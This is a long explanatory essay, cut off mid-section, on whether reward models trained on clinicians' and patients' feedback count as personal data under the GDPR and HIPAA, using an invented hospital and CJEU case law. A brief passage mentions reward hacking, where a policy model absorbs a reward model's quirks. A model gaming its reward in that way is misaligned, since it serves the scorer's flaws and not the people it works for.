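# Whether reward models trained on sensitive feedback are personal data under the GDPR and HIPAA

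## What a reward model is and whose data goes into it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score predicting how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on people's judgments of AI answers, then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Some of those judgments come from patients, clinicians or bank customers and concern messages full of private details. Whether the trained network counts as personal data affects who may share it and what its owner must delete on request. The governing law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) for American hospitals and health insurers.

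The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, they have the language model write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

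For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use automatic checks instead of preference models, such as whether a program passes its tests, but no such check exists for whether a reply to a frightened patient is good. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference models remain valuable for such open-ended work, and one of its two test cases is clinical counselling.

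### From comparisons to scores

The usual training record is a preference pair: a prompt, two answers, and which of the two somebody preferred. Most reward models connect these choices to scores through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, A and B for the answers, and r(x,A) for the score of answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

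The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A scores 3.1 and answer B scores 1.1. The gap is 2, and σ(2) = 1/(1 + e^(−2)) is about 0.88, so the model predicts an 88% chance that a person would prefer A. Equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because only the gap enters the formula.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the worked case, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B. The penalty is also a little over seven times as sensitive to changes in the score gap when the person chose B, the unexpected option, so an unusual judgment has more influence on the weights than a predictable one.

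Researchers call the language model that learns from these scores the policy model. In their counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues ran 200 training steps. At each step, the policy model wrote 16 replies to each of 32 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the update favoured replies that scored above the average for their prompt. The policy model also picks up the reward model's quirks. When the researchers trained on the reward model's scores alone, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. This shows that a reward model can influence a policy model through nothing but scores, although a verbal habit is very different from a patient's medical history.

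### Hospital A

Take an invented hospital, Hospital A, which serves 200,000 patients and runs a chatbot that answers their written questions. From the messages of 4,000 patients it has assembled 12,000 preference pairs, and 60 of its clinicians have picked the better answer in each. On average that makes three pairs per patient and 200 per clinician. Two percent of the hospital's patients are in the dataset. One record looks like this:

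| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Patient code | P-2291 |
| Prompt | I'm 11 weeks pregnant and Dr Lindqvist put my lithium up last week. My sister Marta lost her baby while she was on it. Should I stop taking it tonight? |
| Answer A | Please don't stop lithium on your own, because stopping suddenly can make you ill again. Call your psychiatrist or midwife today and ask them to review the dose. |
| Answer B | Lithium can harm a baby, so stop now and mention it at your next appointment. |
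| Preferred | A |
| Clinician code | C-17 |

A separate file, which stays inside the hospital, matches the codes to names. Hospital A trains a reward model on the 12,000 pairs and wants to work with Hospitals B and C. It could send them the pairs or the trained model, or the three hospitals could train a model together.

Baldo and colleagues at the health company Sword Health trained a reward model on about 30,000 samples, with preferences taken from clinical psychologists' annotations. On test data, the model agreed with the recorded preference 78% of the time. The prompts for training the policy model came from a private set of 10,000 conversation samples. The researchers describe the underlying data as real human conversations, which they anonymised and will not publish. Data that engineers consider anonymised may not meet the legal standard.

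### The people in the data

Clinician C-17 is the person who judged the answers. A single choice between two chatbot replies reveals little about a clinician, but 200 of them give a fair picture of how that clinician thinks patients should be advised. Some designs record more. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each clinician's override of an AI recommendation as a preference. The records hold the patient's condition, the recommendation, what the clinician did instead, the clinician's identity and the patient's later outcome. A second model, trained alongside the reward model, would give each clinician a capability score from 0 to 1 in each clinical domain, which a manager could easily read as a performance rating. The framework grew out of work in a live deployment, but its authors have not yet reported tests of its predictions.

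The patient behind code P-2291 is a "person described", meaning someone whose details appear in the prompt or the answers, whether or not they gave any feedback. In her message, she says she is pregnant and takes lithium. She doesn't mention bipolar disorder, but doctors prescribe lithium mainly for that, so a reader can guess the diagnosis.

The record also includes Marta and Dr Lindqvist, whom the patient mentioned in passing and who never interacted with the chatbot. Marta's lost pregnancy is now in the training data under her first name, and removing the patient's name would not remove it.

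Sometimes the rater is also the person described, as when patients rate the answers to their own questions. Projects that hire raters can limit what those raters reveal. The instructions for *Community Alignment*, a public preference dataset with 3,603 raters in five countries, told raters to judge by their own "preferences, values, and interests" and to leave personally identifiable information out of their prompts (reproduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). A hospital can hardly ask the same of its patients, since a patient who wants advice about her medicine has to describe her situation. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that even in a widely used general-purpose dataset from the AI company Anthropic, prompts can resemble real health worries or legal and financial questions, sometimes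 with identifying context.

### Dataset, reward model and policy model

Hospital A might share or have to delete its feedback dataset or its reward model, and the law may treat the two differently. The feedback dataset is readable text, so anyone who opens the file can read about the lithium. The reward model's weights are billions of numbers with no row for patient P-2291, but trained models can retain traces of individual records.

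In the standard method, the policy model is trained using the reward model's scores, without direct access to the clinicians' choices. But if the hospital uses real patient messages as prompts in the last training step, as Sword Health did, the policy model trains on those messages directly. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy model on the preference pairs themselves, a method known as direct preference optimization. If Hospital A did this, it would have only the dataset and the policy model to assess.

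A reward model can also stay in use after training ends. Lambert describes a method in which the language model drafts several answers and the reward model picks the best one. A hospital that uses this method keeps the reward model running for as long as it runs the chatbot.

### Three kinds of reward model

According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), developers usually assume that people's preferences are alike, merge their judgments by majority vote or a similar rule, and train a single reward model on the result. At Hospital A, that model would be trained on all 12,000 pairs together, without using the clinician codes.

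Other designs store something for each rater. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) every record carries the rater's index, and every rater gets a vector, a short list of numbers that expresses that person's tastes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the score that such a model gives for rater u as

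r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x,y) is a list of numbers summarizing the prompt x and the answer y, 4,096 numbers long in the paper's experiments. The matrix V holds a few directions, shared by all raters, along which answers can be better or worse. The vector w_u records how much rater u cares about each direction and whether the rater favors or disfavors it. With eight directions, one of the settings tested, Hospital A's model would contain 480 numbers about its 60 clinicians, eight under each clinician's code.

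Those numbers may predict very little. Eldagla and colleagues split each rater's vector into a part common to everyone and a personal remainder, then set all the personal remainders to zero. On *Community Alignment*, the model's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, and a second real dataset, *PRISM*, also showed no reliable benefit from the personal part. The method does work when raters have strong personal tastes. On artificial data with planted differences, a rater's own vector beat another rater's by 40 percentage points. The *Community Alignment* raters in the experiment had a median of 225 pairs each, close to the 200 per clinician at Hospital A, so a similar result there would not be surprising. But clinicians judging medical advice may disagree in ways that the general public does not. Even if clinician C-17's vector predicted nothing about that clinician, the model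 would still store it under their code.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes generative reward models, which generate written reasoning, from models that output only a number. The *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), for example, takes a question and exactly two answers, generates a passage of reasoning, and ends with a verdict. The attraction for a hospital is that a clinician can read the reasoning and see where it went wrong.

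People's reasons for their choices can also become training data. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a generative reward model that earns a high reward in training only if it matches both the choices people made and their reasons. To use this method, Hospital A would have to collect written explanations from its clinicians, and an explanation of why answer A was safer would probably mention the pregnancy and the lithium. Unlike a pooled scorer, which returns one number per answer, a generative model returns sentences that can repeat such details.

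### What the starting model already contains

Developers usually build a reward model from a finished language model, adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state into one score. Eldagla and colleagues instead started from an existing reward model, which other developers had built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

So the weights hold traces of other people's data before the hospital adds its own. Lambert gives an example, though not to make a point about privacy. Given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006, an untuned version of Llama 3.1 also named Jeb Bush as governor of Florida and John McCain as a senator from Arizona. These are public facts about public figures, but the model still produced information about named people from its weights. If Hospital A builds on a reward model like the one Eldagla and colleagues used, its own model will combine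 web text, an earlier project's preference data and the hospital's 12,000 pairs, so anyone asking whether it contains personal data has to say which of the three they mean.

### The two laws

The GDPR applies to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Identification can be indirect, for instance through a code number or a combination of health and social details. The regulation covers almost anything an organisation might do with such data, including collecting and storing it. The data subject is the person the data relates to. The controller decides why and how to use the data and has the main duties, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If Hospital A were in Lyon, it would be the controller of its feedback dataset, and a cloud company that trained the reward model on the hospital's instructions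 would be its processor. The GDPR applies to small datasets and to every industry, so a bank collecting customer feedback would be in the same position as the hospital.

HIPAA, a 1996 statute, depends much more on who holds the data. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists three kinds of covered entity: health plans, clearinghouses that convert health information between formats, and providers such as doctors and clinics, if they transmit information electronically in certain standard transactions. An outside firm that helps a covered entity with its health care functions is a business associate, which needs a written contract and is directly liable under some of the rules. Hospital A in Ohio would be a covered entity, and the cloud company its business associate. An organisation that fits neither description has no duties under HIPAA, however much health data it holds. Covered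 entities and business associates must protect "protected health information", which is roughly health information that identifies a patient. HHS's Office for Civil Rights is the enforcer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, meaning information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not apply to de-identified health information, and HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* sets out two ways to de-identify it, Expert Determination and Safe Harbor. Hospital A's staff must handle identifiable messages to train the model, so the hospital cannot avoid these laws entirely, but the status of the finished model still matters a great deal to it. If the GDPR applies and the weights are anonymous, the hospital can send them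 to Hospitals B and C without finding a legal basis for the transfer, and a patient's right to have her data erased does not cover the model. If the weights are personal data, Hospitals B and C take on their own duties when they receive the file, possibly to the 4,000 patients, the 60 clinicians and Marta.

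## When feedback, and a model trained on it, relates to a person

Under the GDPR, information is personal data only if it relates to a person and that person is identifiable. National data protection authorities agree on common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, treat information that fails either condition as anonymous. If the weights of Hospital A's reward model relate to nobody, the hospital does not have to assess how easily someone could identify its patients from them.

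The definition covers "any information", which includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, whether or not they are private. Most of the argument is therefore about the words "relating to".

### Content, purpose and effect

Information relates to a person if its content, its purpose or its effect links it to them. One link is enough.

Information is linked to a person by content when it is about that person. In her message, patient P-2291 says that she is pregnant and takes lithium, so the message relates to her. She also says that Marta lost a baby, so it relates to Marta too.

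Information that is mainly about something else can still relate to a person by purpose, if somebody uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate that person, treat them in a certain way or influence them. The EDPB gives the example of a car's service record, which could show how productive the mechanic is. The clinicians' choices at Hospital A are about chatbot answers, but if the hospital compares them with a senior panel's choices to decide who needs more training, it is using them to evaluate the clinicians.

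The link by effect needs no such intention. For example, the labelling software might log how long each comparison takes so that the IT department can plan server capacity. If the log also shows that clinician C-17 spends four seconds on each pair, a manager could act on that. The EDPB gives the similar example of a taxi firm that collects location data to plan routes and can also see when its drivers take breaks. The EDPB asks for a "concrete possibility" that the person will receive different treatment as a result.

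### One judgment, two people

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam four times and then asked the institute that set it for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script. The Irish data protection commissioner agreed with the institute that exam scripts are not generally personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that his script was personal data.

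In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU found all three links between Nowak and his exam answers. The answers reflected his knowledge and thought processes, the institute had collected them to evaluate him, and the result could affect his chance of entering the profession. The examiner's comments related to Nowak for the same reasons. They also related to the examiner, whose opinion they expressed, and the court accepted that the same information can be the personal data of several people. It held that the exam questions were not the candidate's personal data.

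A clinician who picks the better answer is in the examiner's position. The candidate is harder to identify, because the clinician is marking a chatbot, which has no rights under the GDPR. If a colleague had written answer B, the choice would assess that colleague's advice and relate to both clinicians, much as in Nowak's case. When a machine wrote both answers, the only other person involved is the patient. Choosing answer A implies a view about her, namely that a pregnant woman on lithium shouldn't stop taking it tonight.

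Under a later judgment, the clinician's opinion is enough for the feedback to relate to C-17, even without a link by purpose. The hospital might object that this link is missing, because an exam exists to find out how one particular person performs, whereas Hospital A wants to know which answers are good and would accept any other competent clinician in place of C-17. The CJEU's own contrast between exams and representative surveys, which seek information independent of the respondent, supports that objection.

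That judgment arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision on compensation. The Board then sent 1,104 comments, labelled with codes instead of names, to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, treated the comments as personal data because they expressed their authors' views. The General Court, one level below the CJEU, held that the Supervisor should also have examined the content, purpose and effect of those views.

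The CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) reversed the General Court on this point. The CJEU reasoned that personal opinions express a person's thinking and are "necessarily closely linked" to that person, so the Supervisor did not need to look further to find that the opinions related to the people who expressed them. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's. The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court, where both sides withdrew it before a final ruling, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*.

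### What a bare click resembles

An older CJEU judgment, *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), points the other way. Applicants for Dutch residence permits had asked for the internal note in which a case officer explained the proposed decision. The note contained details such as the applicant's name, nationality and religion, followed by a legal analysis. The court held that the details were personal data but that the analysis in itself was not. The analysis was at most information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. The court added that an applicant can check a date of birth and have it corrected, but cannot do the same with legal reasoning, and that access to the reasoning would serve government transparency rather than the purpose of data protection law.

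This is hard to reconcile with the exam case, Nowak. An examiner's comment also applies a standard to somebody's work, and the CJEU refused to let the consequences for access and correction decide what counts as personal data. The court contrasted its conclusion with what the Dutch judgment said about checking and correcting a legal analysis, but it relied on the same judgment to explain the purpose of the right of access and did not expressly overrule it. In *The law of everything*, the legal scholar Purtova (2018) concludes that Nowak effectively reversed the Dutch judgment, though she notes that courts could limit the Dutch judgment to legal analysis.

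A clinician's bare click, recorded as "pair 4,310, clinician C-17, answer A", resembles the examiner's comment and the Banco Popular comments in how it relates to the clinician. It is very short, but so is a mark out of ten. It also doesn't seem to matter that most colleagues would have clicked the same way. The Single Resolution Board received 23,822 comments and its algorithms flagged 20,101 of them as identical, but the CJEU made no exception for unoriginal opinions.

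A better objection is that the click may not be an opinion. Nobody in the Banco Popular case disputed that the comments were personal views, but C-17 might just be applying the hospital's written guideline, or clicking at random to finish sooner. Even then, the record shows what C-17 did, and the EDPB treats a description of someone's actions as relating to that person by its content. As long as the hospital can match the code to a name, the click is personal data about the clinician when the hospital holds it.

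For the patient, the click looks more like the Dutch legal analysis, because it applies medical standards to her situation and she could not meaningfully check it for accuracy. This makes little difference in the full record, which also contains her own message. It would matter if the hospital removed all the text and patient codes and kept only a table of pair numbers, clinician codes and choices. That table would still relate to the clinicians, but probably not to the patients.

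The clinician's rights over the click would be limited. The CJEU pointed out that exam candidates cannot use the right to correct personal data to change wrong answers, since the errors show what they knew at the time. By the same logic, C-17 could demand a correction if the software had logged a colleague's click under the code C-17, but not because C-17 had later changed their mind.

### From the dataset to the weights

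Nobody who opens the file of weights will find a message or a click in it. That doesn't settle the matter, because the EDPB accepts that information can relate to a person even if it takes further processing to reveal the link, particularly when the information is aggregated. The argument that the weights relate to people in the training data goes like this:

1. Every preference pair relates to at least one person, usually a clinician through the judgment and a patient through the message.
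2. Training adjusts the weights in response to every pair, so the finished weights depend on each person's records.
3. Information can relate to a person even if it takes some processing to reveal the link.
4. By querying the model, somebody can learn something about a particular person that they could not have learned if the hospital had left that person's records out.
5. Therefore the weights relate to that person.

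The argument that the weights are personal data requires the claim that a query can reveal something about one person, which opponents of the argument deny. It isn't enough that the weights depend on everybody's records. The average age of the 4,000 patients also depends on every one of them, and it would be odd to call that average the personal data of 4,000 people.

They reply that the weights describe only general patterns. From the lithium pair and others like it, the model learns to give a higher score to answers that warn against stopping a medicine suddenly, which is a fact about good advice, whoever receives it. The EDPB gives the example "Green is a popular colour". Someone might infer from this that Connor likes green, but that does not make the original sentence about Connor. In another example, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes tend not to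 repay, and applies this to a new applicant. The conclusion relates to the applicant, but that does not make the old records the applicant's data. A patient of Hospital B whose question Hospital A's model scores for the first time is in the same position as the applicant.

The EDPB separates general patterns from personal information by asking whether an inference is "specific" and "meaningful". A specific inference concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under examination, and not be available from general knowledge or data about the general population.

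To test whether an inference about a person relies on their records, a hospital can also train a second model without any data about that person. If the inference works equally well on both models, it cannot have come from the person's records, because the second model was trained without them. If patient P-2291 contributed three pairs, Hospital A would train one model on all 12,000 pairs and another on the remaining 11,997, then put the same questions to both. To run the test for Marta, it would have to remove her sister's message. Two training runs can produce different weights even on identical data, so the hospital would need several runs of each kind to tell one person's influence from chance.

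### A rare patient and an unusual clinician

Suppose one of the 4,000 patients has acute porphyria, a rare disease in which some medicines can trigger severe attacks, and only her three pairs mention it. The model trained on all the pairs gives higher scores to answers that warn porphyria patients about those medicines. The model trained without her pairs may do the same, because its starting model learned from text that included medical literature. If so, the pattern does not rely on her. If only the model trained on her pairs favours the warning, her records caused the preference, but an observer still learns only what a medical textbook would say about the disease. That is general knowledge, so the inference is not meaningful in the EDPB's sense.

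The result changes if the model has learned something specific to her. Say she wrote that her attacks began after dental surgery in Nantes, and only the model trained on her pairs scores answers higher when they mention it. Someone who tried enough sentences could then recover part of her medical history. A model trained to predict clinicians' choices is unlikely to retain such a detail unless it helped with a prediction. But retention is more likely when a record is unlike any other, and the EDPB warns that outliers are often easier to infer from aggregate data.

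Suppose clinician C-41 is the only one of the 60 who thinks pregnant patients should stop lithium immediately. C-41's 200 pairs are less than 2% of the total. If they are spread over every topic, the other clinicians' choices will mostly outweigh C-41's, even though unexpected choices influence the weights more. But a hospital might well send all its lithium questions to one specialist. If that specialist is C-41, the model's lithium scores largely reproduce C-41's opinion, and they would probably change if the hospital retrained the model without C-41's pairs.

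C-41's opinion isn't in any textbook, but a manager who knew who had judged the lithium questions could infer it from the scores and hold it against C-41. That inference seems specific and meaningful, and the CJEU has held that opinions are linked to the people who hold them. So the weights have a stronger link to the unusual clinician than to the patient with the rare disease, which may be surprising for a medical dataset. If the model also stored a vector of preferences under the code C-41, nobody would need the lithium questions to find the link.

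These are thought experiments, and the hospital would have to run the comparison for a real model. They suggest that the same weights can relate to one person in the training data and not to another. The EDPB treats all of a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data as personal data, unless the holder handles the parts separately. Hospital A can put C-41's clicks in a separate file, but it can't as easily separate C-41's influence from the rest of the weights.

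### The "law of everything"

The link by effect could cover many patients whose messages Hospital A never used for training. The hospital uses its reward model to shape what the chatbot tells patients, and the chatbot's advice can change what they do. On a broad reading, the weights would relate to every patient who uses the chatbot.

Purtova warned in 2018 that readings like this would turn data protection into the "law of everything". She started from a 2007 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, under which data could relate to a person if its use affected them, or was likely to, even in a minor way. Sensors now measure more and more of our surroundings, and organisations feed the results to learning algorithms that help decide how to treat people. Because it is uncertain what those algorithms will infer from a piece of data, no one can rule out that it will affect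 someone.

Purtova argues, in a deliberately provocative example, that even the weather can be personal data. On Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven, the city and its partners installed cameras, sound sensors, wifi tracking and a weather station, partly to predict and calm down trouble. Although rainfall is not about anybody, the partners were likely to use the weather readings to assess and influence visitors' behaviour, which links the readings to the visitors by purpose. The cameras and wifi tracking could help to identify those visitors.

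She did not want a narrower definition at the time, because she thought people should have some protection whenever data can affect them. She objected to applying the GDPR's full set of duties to everything, because organisations would buy certificates and checklists to look compliant and regulators would enforce the law only selectively. She described three longer-term options: narrow the definition, match the duties to the risk, or stop distinguishing personal from other data and require at least an impact assessment for all automated processing of information.

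One direct reply, *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023), accepts that the concept of personal data is broad but argues that it still has limits. The exclusion of exam questions in Nowak's case is a small example of such a limit. The CJEU has generally preferred to avoid unreasonable results by applying the law's duties proportionately rather than narrowing its scope, as Purtova recounts of *Lindqvist* (2003) and *Google Spain* (2014). That helps only if the duties can be reduced to match a small risk, and she doubts that they can when nearly all data is personal.

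The EDPB draft also appears to narrow the link by effect. It requires a "concrete possibility" of different treatment, whereas under the 2007 opinion it was enough that different treatment might follow. In the draft's loan example, a general pattern does not become a person's data just because a bank applies it to them, and the same reasoning closely fits a hospital's chatbot users. This reading seems more workable, because otherwise a patient who had contributed nothing to the training data could ask Hospital A to erase her data from the weights, and the hospital would have nothing to remove.

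If C-41's view on lithium influences the chatbot's advice, it could harm patients who follow that advice. Under the narrower reading, though, most of them would have no data protection rights over the weights that helped produce the advice.

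## When a person is identifiable, and to whom

The weights of Hospital A's reward model may reproduce clinician C-41's opinion on lithium and still not be personal data, because the GDPR also requires that C-41 be identifiable. The definition of personal data doesn't specify who must be able to identify C-41. Hospital A can look up C-41 in its code file, but a university that receives a copy of the weights can't.

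A person can be identified without a name. The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" may fit only one passer-by. Similarly, "pregnant, takes lithium, has a sister who lost a baby while taking it" very probably fits only one of Hospital A's 4,000 patients.

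Under the GDPR's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else to identify them, directly or indirectly. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost, time and the state of technology. The CJEU has interpreted this test in a line of five judgments.

### From IP addresses to a press release

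Patrick Breyer sued Germany because federal websites kept his IP address, along with the pages he had opened and the time. His internet provider assigned a new address at each connection, so only the provider could match an address to a subscriber. The German court asked the CJEU which of two criteria to use. Under an "objective" criterion, the address would be personal data for the websites because someone, in this case the provider, could identify him. Under a "relative" criterion, it would be personal data only if the websites themselves could identify him without disproportionate effort.

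In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU held that data can be personal even if no one party holds all the information needed to identify someone. But the website operators in the case also had to have a realistic way to get the internet provider's records. A means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. German law barred the provider from giving names directly to the operators. After a cyberattack, however, the operators could go to the authorities, who could obtain the name from the provider. This legal route made the IP addresses personal data for the operators.

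After *Breyer*, which concerned what the holder of data can find out, the CJEU considered in *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023) what happens when the holder passes data to somebody who knows more. A German association of parts wholesalers wanted repair information from the truck maker Scania, including vehicle identification numbers. Each number identifies a truck, but the registration certificate lists it with the name and address of the certificate's holder. The CJEU held that the number is personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to link it to a person. If the wholesalers had those means, which the German court had to check, the numbers would also indirectly be personal data for Scania when it made them available. By the same reasoning, a software company that can't identify anyone from a reward model would be handling personal data if it supplied the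 model to a hospital that could.

The next case, *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), concerned a standard that IAB Europe, an advertising industry body, had set for recording internet users' consent choices as a string of characters. SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral about auctioning of personal data* explains that the string, combined with a cookie, can be linked to the user's IP address. The CJEU applied the reasoning of *Breyer* to IAB Europe, a private standard-setter that had legal means of obtaining the missing information from others. Some reward models store a vector of numbers for each rater, which is also a coded record of preferences. Hospital A could hardly argue that those vectors are anonymous merely because they look meaningless.

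On the same day, 7 March 2024, the CJEU ruled in *OC v Commission* on a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office about fraud by a scientist it did not name. She argued that she could easily be identified from it, according to Inside Privacy's *European court clarifies concept of personal data*. The General Court disagreed, but the CJEU overturned its ruling. The anti-fraud office knew who she was, but the CJEU examined whether readers could work it out, for instance by combining the release with information on the internet. Those readers included investigative journalists, who are better at research than most people. The General Court later awarded her €50,000 in damages, as LexisNexis' *CJEU clarifies indirect identifiability* (2025) reports.

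### The Banco Popular judgment

The Single Resolution Board's consultation on the failure of Banco Popular had two phases. Shareholders and creditors first registered with proof of their identity and holdings. Those who qualified then received a personal link to a form with seven questions. Software attached a random 33-digit code to each comment. Neither the staff who read the comments nor the consultancy Deloitte could see the registration data. Only the Resolution Board could match a code to a name.

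In late 2019, the European Data Protection Supervisor received five complaints from participants that the Resolution Board's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The Supervisor agreed. He argued that the comments were pseudonymised data, meaning data that can be tied to a person only with additional information kept separately, and that such data remains personal data for everyone who holds it as long as the additional information exists. The General Court annulled his decision because he had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

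The CJEU disagreed with both. It rejected the Supervisor's general rule, holding that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments remained personal data for the Resolution Board, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation while the comments were under its control nor identify the authors in some other way, such as cross-checking with other data.

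The CJEU accepted the Resolution Board's general argument about pseudonymised data, but never decided whether Deloitte met those conditions, because the complaints were about the duty to inform. A controller must tell people who may receive their data when it collects the data, partly so that they can refuse to provide it. The CJEU therefore judged identifiability at the time of collection and from the controller's side. The Resolution Board knew who the authors were, so its privacy statement had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment, which had assessed identifiability from Deloitte's side.

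If Hospital A, in Lyon, plans to send its preference pairs to an outside institute, it should say so when it collects the messages and the clinicians' choices, even if the institute won't be able to identify anybody. It is less clear whether the hospital must do this if it sends only the weights. In the CJEU case, Deloitte received the comments as people had written them, whereas weights are quite different from the pairs used to train them. But if the weights are personal data for the hospital, the court's reasoning seems to cover them too. Adding the institute to a privacy notice takes little effort, so the hospital would be wise to do it anyway.

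Hospital A's codes also protect people less well than the Resolution Board's, which were different for every comment. Hospital A repeats the code C-17 on about 200 pairs, so a recipient can collect one clinician's opinions and look for somebody who fits them. The hospital could fix this by giving every pair its own code before sharing the data, but then the recipient couldn't train a model that stores a vector for each rater.

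### How regulators would apply the cases

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation turn these judgments into practical advice. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, and it could take a while: *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interests as a ground for using personal data, was adopted in draft in October 2024 and in final form in November 2026. The anonymisation draft also contains three technical criteria for testing a dataset, which build on the legal analysis described here.

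Under the EDPB's approach, an organisation first asks for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. If it intends to keep the data to itself, its own perspective matters. If it intends to pass the data to someone else for their independent use, the recipient's perspective generally matters. Data open to many people has to be anonymous for all of them. The organisation can leave out people who have no access and are unlikely to get it, but unauthorised people may still count. The EDPB's examples include rogue employees, unethical companies, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals.

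Under a draft EDPB rule, whether data are personal for a processor depends on whether the organisation it works for can identify the people concerned. In the EDPB's example, an online retailer sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the excerpts are personal data for the agency too. The EDPB derives this rule from the purpose of the GDPR, which a controller could otherwise escape by outsourcing the work. The CJEU did not lay down the rule in the Banco Popular case. The Supervisor had stressed that Deloitte was working under a contract and was not a controller, yet the CJEU accepted that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. The draft rule may therefore be challenged.

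Passing data on can change whether it counts as personal data. Suppose a research institute can't identify anyone from a file but is reasonably likely to send it to a company that might be able to. The EDPB, following the CJEU, would treat the file as personal data for the transfer and for whatever the company does with it afterwards. The file would also indirectly become personal data for the institute.

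For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identifying someone must be insignificant in reality, but it need not be zero. The EDPB looks beyond an organisation's own skills when assessing this likelihood. For example, it counts a re-identification technique that a business partner can't carry out but could easily hire someone to perform. The EDPB is also wary of the argument that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident.

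The EDPB gives a legal ban more weight than a contractual one. It generally assumes that people obey the law, so it usually disregards a means of identification that the law prohibits. Evidence can defeat that assumption, for example by showing that nobody enforces the ban or that people have broken it in comparable situations. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company wants to share data with a public authority and keeps the re-identification key on its own poorly secured servers. The data is anonymous for the authority, which the law effectively restrains, but not for foreign hackers who might intercept it and then steal the key.

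A contract binds only its parties, who can revise or ignore it. The EDPB therefore accepts contractual terms only as a complement to technical measures, and asks whether they are reliable, verifiable and enforceable. If Hospital A sends its weights to an institute with a clause that says "the recipient shall not attempt to identify any person", the clause reduces the risk a little but doesn't make the weights anonymous when the institute could identify C-41 in an afternoon.

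The time it takes to identify someone depends increasingly on software. According to the EDPB, most documented techniques already run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time, and anyone can rent computing power for the heavier ones. Finding the additional information is often harder, particularly when it is scattered across many places. The EDPB expects AI, especially agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to cut the cost of running the techniques, and says AI may also speed up the search for additional information, at least in public sources. A curious person trying to identify the porphyria patient whose attacks began after dental surgery in Nantes might give up after two evenings of reading patient forums for a matching post, but an agent could search far more of them overnight. The EDPB advises organisations to reassess anonymised data periodically because it can become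 personal again.

### One set of weights in four hands

Suppose Hospital A sent all its lithium questions to C-41, and anyone with a copy of the weights can infer C-41's view by using them to score a few hundred invented answers. Four holders of the same weights could then have different duties.

Hospital A can identify C-41 because it has the code file and the records showing who judged which questions, so the weights are personal data for the hospital. Deleting the code file probably wouldn't change that, since the head of psychiatry would remember who had handled the lithium questions.

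A contractor runs the model on its own servers and returns scores for the hospital's new chatbot answers. Its staff have never heard of C-41. Under the EDPB draft, the weights are still personal data for the contractor because it works on the hospital's behalf, so identifiability is judged from the hospital's perspective. The contractor needs a GDPR-compliant contract, must keep the weights secure, and must tell the hospital about a breach.

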